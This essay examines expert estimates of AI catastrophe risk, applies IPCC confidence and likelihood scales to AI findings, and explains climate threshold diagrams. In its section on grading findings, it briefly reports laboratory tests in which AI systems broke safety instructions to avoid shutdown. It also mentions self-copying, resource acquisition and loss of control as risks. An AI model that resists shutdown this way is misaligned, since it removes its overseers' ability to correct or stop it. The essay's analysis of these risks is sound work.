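### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Saeri and colleagues respond to the comparison with tournaments by noting that the definitions of catastrophe differed. Theirs began at 1 million deaths, whereas the tournaments, which estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, required about 800 million. The choice of threshold can greatly affect the probability. If every tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event three times less likely, a catastrophe of 800 million deaths is about 24 times less likely than one of 1 million. If every tenfold rise makes it ten times less likely, the factor is 800.

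The last three rows of the table support this reply. Experts on a single panel put the chance of a large accident at about 16 percent and the chance of a tenth of humanity dying at 1 percent or less. The superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about a large accident. Different definitions therefore probably explain most of the apparent gap for 2030.

They do not explain all of it. The 16 percent covers every kind of AI-driven event, with a threshold of only 50 deaths, whereas the 21.5 percent covers one risk out of 24, with a threshold of a million deaths. If deaths were the only criterion, the Delphi figure should be far lower. But its definition of catastrophe also includes intangible harms, such as total surveillance, and some experts added up financial losses over time. In comments on scams and cyberattacks, panellists referred to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion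 a year, which is $100 billion divided by five, and wrote that losses had already passed it.

American crime figures show how much this way of counting matters. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an FBI figure of nearly $21 billion for victims' losses to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even if AI progress is slow, the median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating between these forecasts gives a total of roughly $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI played a part in three-fifths of those losses, that share would count as a catastrophe under the cumulative reading, even though possibly nobody would notice a catastrophe happening.

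News coverage tends to omit this distinction. The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, summarised the result as at least a 10 percent chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The summary is accurate, but many readers will remember the million deaths, even though the $100 billion loss is by far the easiest of the three thresholds to reach.

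Saeri and colleagues also argue that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a weak defence, because estimates of 2 percent and 20 percent would also agree by that standard but could justify very different policies. More usefully, they caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They also describe 10 percent as a convenient reference level, and say that small changes to the rubric could move some risks above or below it.

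### Who answered, and who did not

The choice of panel still greatly affects estimates for the most extreme outcomes. In the 2023 tournament, domain experts gave 3 percent and superforecasters 0.38 percent on the same question about extinction, so different thresholds cannot explain the eightfold gap. Saeri and colleagues accept that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do. They chose domain experts anyway because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That is a good reason to trust the experts' ranking more than a forecaster's, but a much weaker reason to trust their percentages.

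According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups in the tournament had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to test results that AI systems later achieved.

Self-selection probably raised the Delphi figures as well, since worried people may have been keener to take part. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. Even if the 20 percent response rate held for dangerous capabilities, and everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the chance of catastrophe at only 1 percent, the average over all the invited experts would still be about 5 percent. Self-selection could therefore have raised an average of 5 percent to 21.5 percent, but not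 an average of 0.1 percent, unless the invitation list was itself heavily skewed.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. The other sees future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The survey also asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff averaged 3.57. A panel's average answer therefore depends heavily on its mix of safety researchers and industry staff.

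Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

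Field also gave respondents short, randomly chosen texts to read, which barely changed their opinions. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but Rosenberg and colleagues' participants debated for far longer and did not change their views much either, so missing information is unlikely to be the main cause of the dispute.

Some of the disagreement is about which kind of AI risk matters. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that it comes from "rogue AI" and said the real danger was slow structural harm, such as fake news and growing inequality. Someone with that view may seem sceptical in a survey about extinction but pessimistic in one about trust in elections. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks separately, so they could record such a view, which a single question about AI catastrophe would miss.

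### Testing the numbers before 2030

Waiting until September 2030 would reveal little about whether any single estimate is right. Suppose a reader thinks the true chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is equally likely to be 21.5 percent or 1 percent. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher figure falls only from 50 to 44 percent, because no catastrophe was the more likely outcome under either figure.

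The experts' estimates for the lower severity levels can be tested sooner. Some panellists refused to put any weight on "negligible" or "minor" harm because, they wrote, AI had already caused worse. Researchers could check now which level each risk has reached since September 2025. If AI-enabled fraud has already cost more than $1 million, all the weight that experts put on the two lowest levels was misplaced, and the amount is a first measure of their accuracy. Before checking, researchers would have to decide how to separate losses caused by AI from those that would have happened anyway.

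Swapping the panels' questions would show how much of the gap between their answers comes from wording. Superforecasters could fill in the Delphi form while the Delphi experts answer the questions about 50 deaths and the death of a tenth of humanity. The definitions would explain the gap if each group's answers then resembled the other's original ones, but if the Delphi experts still gave higher answers to every question, the gap would come from who was on each panel.

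Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions will also have answers soon. The FBI's total for 2026 will show whether cybercrime losses are nearer the $25 billion that the median expert expects with slow AI progress or the $31 billion expected with rapid progress. The panel estimated a 25 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

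Even good results on such questions would be weak evidence about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

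Someone has to judge intangible harms, because no agency publishes a figure for lost trust or weakened democracy. One option is to ask experts to predict what a majority of their panel will later agree has happened, but these forecasts are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its first announcement of the LEAP panel, after readers noticed that it had presented forecasts of the panel's later opinion as ordinary probabilities of the events themselves. A safer method would be to name a few independent judges in advance and give them written examples of what would count as each level of harm.

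## Confidence and likelihood language

The Delphi panel's estimate of a 21.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities has far weaker support than a 21.5 percent failure rate calculated from the repair records of a thousand hospital generators. IPCC authors show such differences by using two scales. A likelihood term gives the probability of an outcome, and a confidence level indicates how well the research supports the finding.

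### From evidence and agreement to confidence

The current scales come from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), in which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues ask each author team to make two judgments about a finding before grading it. The team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion, so ten studies of one data set may count for less than three studies that each use a different one.

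The team then combines the two judgments into a confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but two teams may give different levels to the same combination. The note does set some limits on when a team may assign a level at all:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
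| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

The note's wording leaves three cells without a rule. Climate authors can probably manage without one, but much AI research falls in those cells, so AI assessors would need to write rules for them.

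Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low and very low confidence for areas of major concern, and want authors to explain why they present such a finding. They also say that a confidence level is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of being right. Each confidence level needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and how the team weighed it. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own assessments before discussing them. The IPCC uses the same five confidence levels for the risk transitions in its threshold diagrams.

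### The likelihood terms

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | over 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

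The ranges overlap. An outcome with a probability of 97 percent is likely, very likely and extremely likely, so "likely" sets a minimum probability but no maximum. In practice, a reader can guess that authors who wrote "likely" could not support "very likely". The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and under the note authors should preferably give a numerical range, such as 90–95 percent, when they have one. They must not use "about as likely as not", which means a probability between 33 and 66 percent, to mean that they don't know.

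Most findings have either a confidence level or a likelihood term. A likelihood term without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

### Grading one climate finding

For example, the IPCC uses both scales to grade climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Its 2021 report gives a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The steps in the 2010 note lead to that range as follows.

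1. Word the finding so that it could be wrong. "Carbon dioxide warms the planet" needs no grade, since the note lets authors state overwhelming findings as fact. "Climate sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C" does need one.
2. Judge the evidence. Researchers have estimated sensitivity from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, from the warming since the nineteenth century, from ancient climates, and from comparisons of climate models with observations. These lines are largely independent, so the evidence is robust.
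3. Judge the agreement. The four lines give overlapping answers, which supports high agreement.
4. Choose the precision. The evidence is good enough for a range with a probability, and "very likely" means at least a 90 percent chance that the true value lies inside it.
5. Check the confidence in each part. The evidence firmly excludes very low values but can't rule out values above 5°C. The authors therefore gave the 2°C end high confidence and the 5°C end medium confidence.

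The last step matters most to someone who plans for the worst case. The IPCC's older range for equilibrium climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, did not show which end was less well supported.

### Why the guidance changed

In its first common guidance, written in 2000, the IPCC defined confidence as a probability, with "high confidence" meaning 67 to 95 percent. For the 2007 report, it added a likelihood scale but kept numbers for confidence, with "high" now meaning about 8 chances in 10. It could therefore be unclear how a "high confidence" finding differed from a "likely" one. The panel's three working groups also used the scales differently. In 2010, an independent review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies, criticised authors who had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence.

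Authors met in California that July to revise the rules. Their report, IPCC (2010), notes that common terms can mean different things in different disciplines and languages. The revision removed the numbers from the confidence scale. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the aim was to separate the scales more clearly and make the working groups use them consistently.

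The 2010 framework only partly succeeded. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later special reports, notes complaints that authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were still unclear. The special reports also continued an earlier shift towards confidence terms. The IPCC nevertheless kept the 2010 scales for its sixth assessment. According to the IPCC, the seventh cycle began in July 2023. The panel is discussing its methods again, and workshop material from the IPCC (2026) covers artificial intelligence, systematic reviews and the evaluation of past policies.

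### How readers understand the words

A scale of words works only if readers attach roughly the intended probabilities to them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this by giving people sentences from the 2007 report and asking what probability the authors had in mind. Their first experiment, published in 2009, had about 220 participants in the United States. A later one, published in 2014, had more than 10,000 participants across 24 countries and 17 languages.

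In both experiments people placed the terms closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the official table. This matters most at the extremes. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 75 percent, when the IPCC means at least 90, puts the chance that the event will not happen at 25 percent instead of at most 10. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25 percent likewise overestimates the danger by a factor of at least two and a half.

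Budescu's team also printed the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90 percent)". People's estimates moved closer to the official meaning, they separated the terms more clearly, and answers in different languages became more alike. Some of this is unsurprising, since readers could now see the answer on the page. Part of the original pull towards the middle may also come from careless answers, because someone who misjudges a 95 percent event can be 95 points too low but only 5 too high. The practical case for printing the range still holds, because it takes up only a few characters and readers evidently do not look up the table for themselves.

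Numbers would also help because, as Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge, readers may interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the outcome seems. They could take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a hospital outage and another for an AI system that escapes control. The word would then be most misleading when the minister compares unlike risks.

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of people who had written for the IPCC. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts and followed it more often. Respondents' confidence also depended more on evidence than on agreement, although the 2010 note does not give evidence more weight.

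### What a confidence level means

Suppose an assessor writes that an attack on hospitals is "likely (medium confidence)". "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent. It is less clear what "medium confidence" adds, and there are three main answers.

Confidence might be a second-order probability, meaning the probability that a likelihood estimate is right. Suppose an assessor is 60 percent sure that the chance of an attack is 80 percent, and 40 percent sure that it is 30 percent. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60 percent. Someone making a single decision can use that figure and ignore the two estimates behind it. On this reading, confidence shows how far the overall estimate could move after more research, but adds nothing further to the decision. The 2010 note also rules this reading out, since it states that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability.

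Confidence might instead measure the amount and quality of the evidence. If a coin lands heads in five of ten tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent. If it lands heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, the estimate is the same but the evidence is much stronger. This reading fits the note's definition best, but the minister still can't tell from the definition whether to spend less on a "likely, low confidence" attack than on a "likely, high confidence" one.

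The third possibility is that authors need high confidence before they can state a probability. Parts of the note read this way, since they say that confidence "should be" high or very high when authors give a likelihood for an event. Elsewhere the note implies that authors can give a probability with lower confidence as long as they state the confidence level, and the 2021 report did so for the upper end of climate sensitivity. A strict requirement for high confidence would also prevent authors from giving probabilities for new dangers, which have the least evidence.

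In 2017 the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed an answer that gives confidence a role in decisions. They treat it as governing how wide a range of probabilities the decision-maker should consider. A narrow range is informative but easy to doubt. To be more confident that the range covers every reasonable estimate, the assessor has to widen it. For an attack that closes a third of a country's hospitals, the ranges might be these:

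| Confidence | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| Low | 2–3% |
| Medium | 1–4% |
| High | 0.5–12% |

Which row to use depends on the stakes. Suppose the attack would cost £1 billion and a £50 million programme would prevent it. A cautious minister compares the programme's cost with the highest expected loss in the chosen range. With the medium-confidence range, that loss is 4 percent of £1 billion, or £40 million, so the programme is not worth buying. With the high-confidence range, it is £120 million, so the programme is well worth buying. If the minister judges that a mistake could kill many people, they should use the high-confidence range.

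This account explains the two-part grade for climate sensitivity. To have high confidence in the upper end, the assessors would have had to move it above 5°C. The account also matches how experts seem to read the terms. Kause and colleagues found that experts gave wider probability intervals when a likelihood term came with medium confidence than with high confidence.

Using wider ranges for decisions that need more confidence raises serious objections. IPCC authors normally publish one range with one confidence level, so a team would have to produce several ranges for each finding before a minister who needs more confidence could use a wider one. No rule fixes how much wider each range should be, so two teams could agree about all the evidence and still choose 0.5–12 percent and 0.1–30 percent. Many decision theorists would also object that a person should hold one set of beliefs and use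 it for every choice, whereas this minister might plan for a 4 percent chance in one decision and a 12 percent chance in another. That objection is perhaps the least worrying, since engineers do something similar when they add a larger safety margin to a dam than to a garden wall. The lack of a rule is worse, because anyone who wants a programme approved can ask for a wider range.

The probability range for loss of control might have to run from almost zero to more than half to deserve high confidence. A cautious decision rule would then use only the upper figure. The proposal works best where evidence limits the range at both ends, as it does for climate sensitivity.

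### How two international AI reports express uncertainty

The closest AI counterparts to the IPCC's reports do not use its two scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes uncertainty in ordinary words in its summary and its sections on reliability, loss of control and jobs. It states that general-purpose AI "will likely automate" a wide range of cognitive tasks, without defining "likely", and describes loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

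These sections contain much of the information needed to assign a confidence grade. Each one lists gaps in the evidence, and the introduction separates risks with robust empirical evidence from those for which researchers rely on laboratory studies, modelling or theory. Principles set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* also require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. On jobs, for example, Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. But the sections lack a common scale that would let a reader compare the evidence on jobs with the evidence on loss of control.

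Bengio and colleagues do give some forecasts as numbers. Forecasting experts gave a median 20 percent chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. In another study, experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and even odds that it would solve 75 percent by 2030. The best score had already reached 88 percent in 2026, on a version that includes much harder problems. It would take more than one such surprise to discredit forecasts of even odds, but repeated surprises could, whereas nobody could score a phrase like "will likely automate" in this way.

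The second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), is a United Nations panel of 40 experts. Its preliminary report of July 2026 does not grade its findings or define likelihood terms, but it lists seven areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including effects on jobs, the malicious use of biology and chemistry, and the effectiveness of governance. The list is useful, but it in effect creates only two levels of confidence and leaves readers to assume that everything else in the report has similar support. For example, a count of AI models by country appears as well supported as the claim that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy.

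The 2010 note offers a finer classification. It has six criteria, which match the wording of a finding to what the assessors know:

| What the assessors know | What they may state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not even the direction | Evidence and agreement only | Effect of AI companions on loneliness |
| The direction but not the size | Confidence, if possible | AI lowers the skill needed to make biological weapons |
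| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | Hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health crisis |
| A range | Likelihood for the range, if possible | Algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year |
| A probability | Likelihood | In 2025, leading systems finished about 80% of well-specified 30-minute software tasks |
| A full distribution | Percentiles or a graph | Sea-level rise from ice sheets |

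The biological example comes from the UN panel, and the other AI examples come from Bengio and colleagues. Most of the minister's worries belong in the first two rows, where the note allows no probabilities.

### Two findings in IPCC form

Bengio and colleagues summarise the evidence on jobs as "no effect on overall employment" but some declining demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The 2010 note advises grading causes and effects separately, which splits this summary into three claims. The grades below are illustrative, and another team could reasonably move any of them by one level.

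| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies have detected no effect of AI on total employment in the United States and Denmark | Medium | High | Medium |
| Young Americans' employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers | Medium | High | High |
| AI caused much of that fall | Limited | Medium | None assigned |

The first row corrects the original, since failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. The gap between the second and third rows is also new. The UN panel puts the relative fall at roughly 15 percent for Americans aged 22 to 25, and reports near-zero effects in Danish data. The panel takes this to suggest that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, so the Danish result doesn't refute the American one. But most studies measure an occupation's "exposure" to AI,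 which is how much of its work AI could do, rather than how much employers use AI. The fall could therefore have other causes. The doubt is about what caused the fall, not whether it happened, and a minister considering a retraining scheme for young writers would want to know that.

A hurried reader of the table may apply "high confidence" to the 15 percent figure, but it covers only the direction of the fall. The 15 percent needs its own range. If the assessors wrote that AI "likely" caused the fall, they would be claiming a probability of at least 66 percent, which no study has estimated. The confidence levels also look more standardized than they are. IPCC authors face thousands of review comments, whereas a company might settle on "medium" in its own risk assessment after one afternoon's discussion.

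The UN panel's claim about losing control of AI agents also becomes clearer when an assessor divides it into parts. In laboratory tests, researchers have directly observed AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down, so the assessor can state this as fact. The claim that more autonomy increases the risk of losing control might have limited evidence and medium agreement. The note has no rule for this combination, so the safest course is to publish those two judgments without a confidence level. For a severe loss of control by 2030, the evidence is limited and agreement is low. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find such outcomes implausible while others consider even human extinction plausible. In this case the note allows no confidence level, and its criteria would not support a likelihood term either.

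An assessor under pressure to fill the last column might write "unlikely", which covers probabilities from 0 to 33 percent. Even that wide range would be false precision, because the assessor would be claiming, without knowing, that the probability is below a third. Many readers would also be reassured, even though the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe would count as "unlikely".

The scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI, which would count as "exceptionally unlikely", a term that covers everything up to 1 percent. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, yet both would get the same term. For outcomes this severe, assessors should give a numerical probability,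 its range and a confidence level whenever they have a basis for a number. Otherwise, they should describe the evidence and the disagreement and give no probability.

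## Threshold diagrams in climate assessment

A confidence level applies to a single finding. Governments also want to see how each of many different risks grows as the planet warms, and since 2001 IPCC authors have charted these risks as coloured columns. They nicknamed the chart "burning embers" because its original colours ran from white through yellow to red. Climate researchers now call each column an ember.

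### How to read burning embers

The vertical axis usually shows global warming in degrees above the average for 1850–1900. Each column stands for one risk, which may be as narrow as the loss of a type of coral or as broad as one of the five Reasons for Concern. A reader picks a temperature, moves across to a column and notes the colour. Zommers and colleagues give the meanings that the colours have had since the 2014 report:

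| Colour | Risk level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | Impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Purple | Very high | Very high on every criterion for a key risk, including irreversible damage and limits to adaptation |

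The colours blend into one another because nobody can tie a change in risk to an exact temperature. Each blend represents a transition between risk levels that starts at one temperature and ends at another. For a typical risk in the IPCC's regional chapters, Marbaix and colleagues calculate that the transition from moderate to high runs from 1.5 to 2°C. The column for such a risk would be yellow at 1.4°C, orange at 1.75°C and red at 2.1°C. Recent diagrams also mark each transition with a confidence level, from low to very high.

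The boundary between white and yellow depends on what scientists can detect, so better monitoring could move it to a lower temperature even if the damage stayed the same. The boundaries of red and purple instead depend mainly on how bad the damage is.

The 2001 diagram uses temperature for its axis because most studies of climate impacts could be related to it, as could greenhouse gas concentrations. The drawback is that 2°C of warming looks the same whether it arrives in 2050 or 2100, although slower warming gives people more time to adapt. The diagram also doesn't show how probable the impacts are.

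Readers can use the diagram to compare the temperatures at which risks change level, without needing a common unit of harm. At 2°C, for example, the risk to warm-water corals is very high, while the risk to cold-water corals is still undetectable. Marbaix and colleagues caution that two red columns are not necessarily equally bad, because the harms differ in nature.

### Why there is no green, and what purple added

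*The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012), which drew on interviews with 11 scientists who had worked on the IPCC's diagram, traces the idea of colouring climate risk to a "traffic light" chart from the early 1990s. That chart turned from green to amber at 1°C above pre-industrial levels and to red at 2°C, and its designers used it to propose targets. The IPCC team tried a similar scheme for the 2001 diagram but replaced the green with white, because readers might think that some amount of warming was safe.

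Early drafts also had some blue in the column for global aggregate impacts, because some economic studies found net gains from slight warming. The authors removed the blue because other studies found losses even from slight warming. White then had to cover both small gains and small losses, so the finished chart did not show that economists disagreed about which to expect.

Mahony and Hulme report that the diagram's authors chose the order of the columns partly because they found it the most attractive. In this order, yellow begins at a higher temperature in each column from the second to the fifth, creating a rising diagonal that has no scientific meaning.

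Until 2014, red was the highest level, so a risk that turned red at 2°C looked no worse at 5°C, even if by then the damage was permanent and people had run out of ways to cope. Purple, added that year, separates these cases. The distinction matters to a finance ministry because spending on sea walls or new crops can still do a good deal to reduce many red risks, but much less to reduce purple ones. Purple now has the same problem that red had. Marbaix and colleagues find that more than a tenth of the risks are already purple at about 2 to 2.5°C, and the diagram can't show them getting any worse.

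### Eight authors, three rounds: the 2019 land report

The authors agreed at their meetings where to place the colours in the first diagrams and kept no systematic record of how they decided. Two special reports in 2019, on land and on the oceans, tried to make the process easier to check.

The land team borrowed from the Delphi method and SHELF. It settled its research question, its rules for recruiting experts and its plan for analysing the answers before anyone gave a judgment (Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019, *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development Supplementary Material*). The eight experts were all report authors but came from different chapters, regions and disciplines.

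The team first reviewed more than 300 papers and entered the findings in a shared table, with columns for the impact at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5°C. Many papers gave no figure for any of these temperatures, so the experts had to judge where those findings belonged on the axis.

Because the team published the table, outsiders can check it for mistakes. One row records a finding that maize and soybean yields fall by 6 percent for each day above 30°C. It then lists a loss of 6 percent per hot day at 1°C of warming, 12 percent at 2°C and so on up to 30 percent. But the finding concerns the number of hot days, and does not imply that the loss per hot day grows with warming. One bad row among hundreds probably did little harm, but nobody could have found a similar mistake in the 2001 assessment.

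The experts then agreed on what each risk level meant. For instance, they counted a risk as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people or to affect between 50 and 300 million hectares. Numbers like these make a judgment easier to challenge. They also set an exchange rate between people and land, as a severity scale does between deaths and money. This rate is hard to accept because 300 million hectares is nearly the area of India.

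The elicitation had three rounds:

1. For each transition in each ember, every expert privately gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate of the temperature, with reasons. The organisers removed the names, plotted the answers and showed them to the group.
2. The experts could revise their answers, again in private. They usually went back to the papers where their first answer had differed from the others.
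3. The group met with a facilitator. One expert presented each ember and the evidence for it, and the group discussed every transition until it reached a consensus.

Zommers and colleagues show how this worked for food stability, the risk that food supplies become unreliable. In the first round, the experts gave differing temperatures for each of the three transitions. By the second round, after the experts had read one another's reasons, the spread had narrowed for the transitions from undetectable to moderate and from high to very high, but had hardly changed for the transition from moderate to high. The group agreed on a temperature range for each transition in the final discussion. In the finished ember, the risk is roughly high at 1.5°C.

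The experts still disagreed about one transition when they met for the third round, which is good evidence that the earlier private rounds did not push them into agreement. But the third round required a consensus, and the published ember shows that transition in the same style as the others. Readers have to find the plots of the earlier rounds to learn about the disagreement.

Some of the agreement came from settling definitions. A risk counts as very high only if the ability to adapt is limited, and the experts had been defining that limit differently. Once they agreed on a definition, their range for the transition to very high risk narrowed, even though they had learned nothing new about the climate.

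### Nine scores added together: the 2019 ocean report

*Sea Level Rise and Implications for Low-Lying Islands, Coasts and Communities* (Oppenheimer, Glavovic and colleagues, 2019), the ocean report's chapter on coasts, scored risk with points instead of using rounds. It sets out the metrics, the scoring and the reasons for the scores. Eight people, some from outside the chapter team, assessed the risk in 2100 for four kinds of coast: wealthy cities, large farmed deltas in the tropics, towns on atoll islands, and Arctic communities. They used real places as guides, such as New York, Rotterdam and Shanghai for the wealthy cities. The axis showed sea-level rise instead of temperature.

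Five of the nine metrics add to the risk. Three are hazards: flooding, erosion, and salt getting into soil and fresh water. The other two are the density of buildings and other assets, and the damage already done to the ecosystems that shield the coast. The remaining four subtract from the risk. They are responses, namely engineered defences, restored ecosystems, moving people and property away, and preventing the ground from sinking. The assessors scored all nine for the present day and for sea-level rises of 43, 84 and 110 centimetres.

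The total ranged from 0 to 75 and fell into one of nine bands, from undetectable to extremely high, with intermediate bands such as "moderate to high". Suppose, for simplicity, that the bands are equally wide. A city with 50 points of risk and 10 points of protection scores 40, which is high. If it did everything possible and earned 28 points of protection, it would score 22, which is moderate.

Each coast has two columns for this reason. One assumes little more adaptation than today. The other assumes an ambitious programme with almost no financial, social or political obstacles, so it shows the best that people could do rather than what they probably will do. The gap between the columns shows how much adaptation might reduce the risk. A single column cannot show this, and readers may not be able to tell how much adaptation it assumes. In 2018, the IPCC assessed illness and death from heat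 counting only the adaptation that people undertake without planning. The risk between 1.5 and 2.5°C ran from a little above moderate to high. In 2022, it considered three levels of adaptation, and the range widened to run from moderate to very high.

Anyone who disputes one of the nine scores can change it and recalculate the total. Adding the scores is the method's weak point, because points for a sea wall can cancel points for salty groundwater, although a wall may do little to keep salt out of a well. Zommers and colleagues accept that the link between the total score and the actual risk needs further validation. The IPCC also notes beside the published data that the scores cover changes in extreme sea levels only when higher average seas cause them directly, so stronger cyclones could raise the risk further.

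The land team recorded how far its experts disagreed but could have stated its criteria more clearly. The ocean team had clear criteria, but its eight assessors did not score in independent rounds, so nobody can tell whether they would have given the same scores separately. Zommers and colleagues suggest combining the methods by having experts score the metrics privately over several rounds and then meet to discuss their differences. This seems the best of the available designs, although it would take volunteer authors a lot of time.

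### A narrow range or a confident one

Risk transitions also involve a trade-off between a narrow range and high confidence. Suppose eight experts put the middle of a transition at 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.3°C. A range of 1.4 to 1.7°C would help a government choose between limits of 1.5 and 2°C, but it includes only five of the eight estimates. A range of 1.2 to 2.3°C includes all eight and deserves more confidence, but it is much less useful for that choice.

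The land report's experts looked for the narrowest range that still kept confidence as high as possible. They had no formula for this, so another group with the same evidence could reasonably have chosen a wider range and a higher confidence grade. Readers therefore have to consider the grade together with the width of the range. "High confidence" in a transition that spans 1.5°C may reflect no more knowledge than "medium confidence" in one that spans 0.5°C.

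For global aggregate impacts, the IPCC's 2022 report gives two ranges for the same transition instead of choosing one, with more confidence in the wider range. This is close to what Bradley, Helgeson and Hill proposed.

### Why the thresholds moved

In most cases, later assessments have placed the same level of risk at a lower temperature. Zommers and colleagues cite a comparison in which the midpoint between moderate and high risk, averaged across the Reasons for Concern, fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 assessment to 1.5°C in the 2007 one. The largest change was for large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The threshold for high risk from these events was about 5.5°C above pre-industrial levels in the 2001 assessment and had fallen below 2°C by 2018.

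New science is the most natural explanation, and a strong one for the ice sheets. The threshold was lowered in 2014 mainly because of evidence that ice sheets had shrunk during a warm period more than 120,000 years ago, when the planet was at most 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet might already have begun an unstable retreat. Oppenheimer and colleagues report that sea level in that earlier warm period was 6 to 9 metres higher than today. But they have low confidence in using the period as a direct guide to the future, partly because it is unclear which ice sheets melted and when, and because changes in the Earth's orbit also affected the ice. The evidence is therefore a good reason to abandon 5.5°C but a much weaker reason to prefer any particular lower figure.

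Changes in definitions have also moved some thresholds, though not always downwards. The 2014 assessment put the thresholds for extreme weather risk at slightly higher temperatures than the 2007 assessment did. Zommers and colleagues think this is probably partly because of a new rule that a moderate risk must have impacts attributable to climate change, which is hard to show for a single storm or drought. They also advise against reading much into small differences from 2001, because that year's assessment used broad temperature bands. The purple risk level cannot explain the fall in thresholds between 2001 and 2007, because the IPCC introduced it only later.

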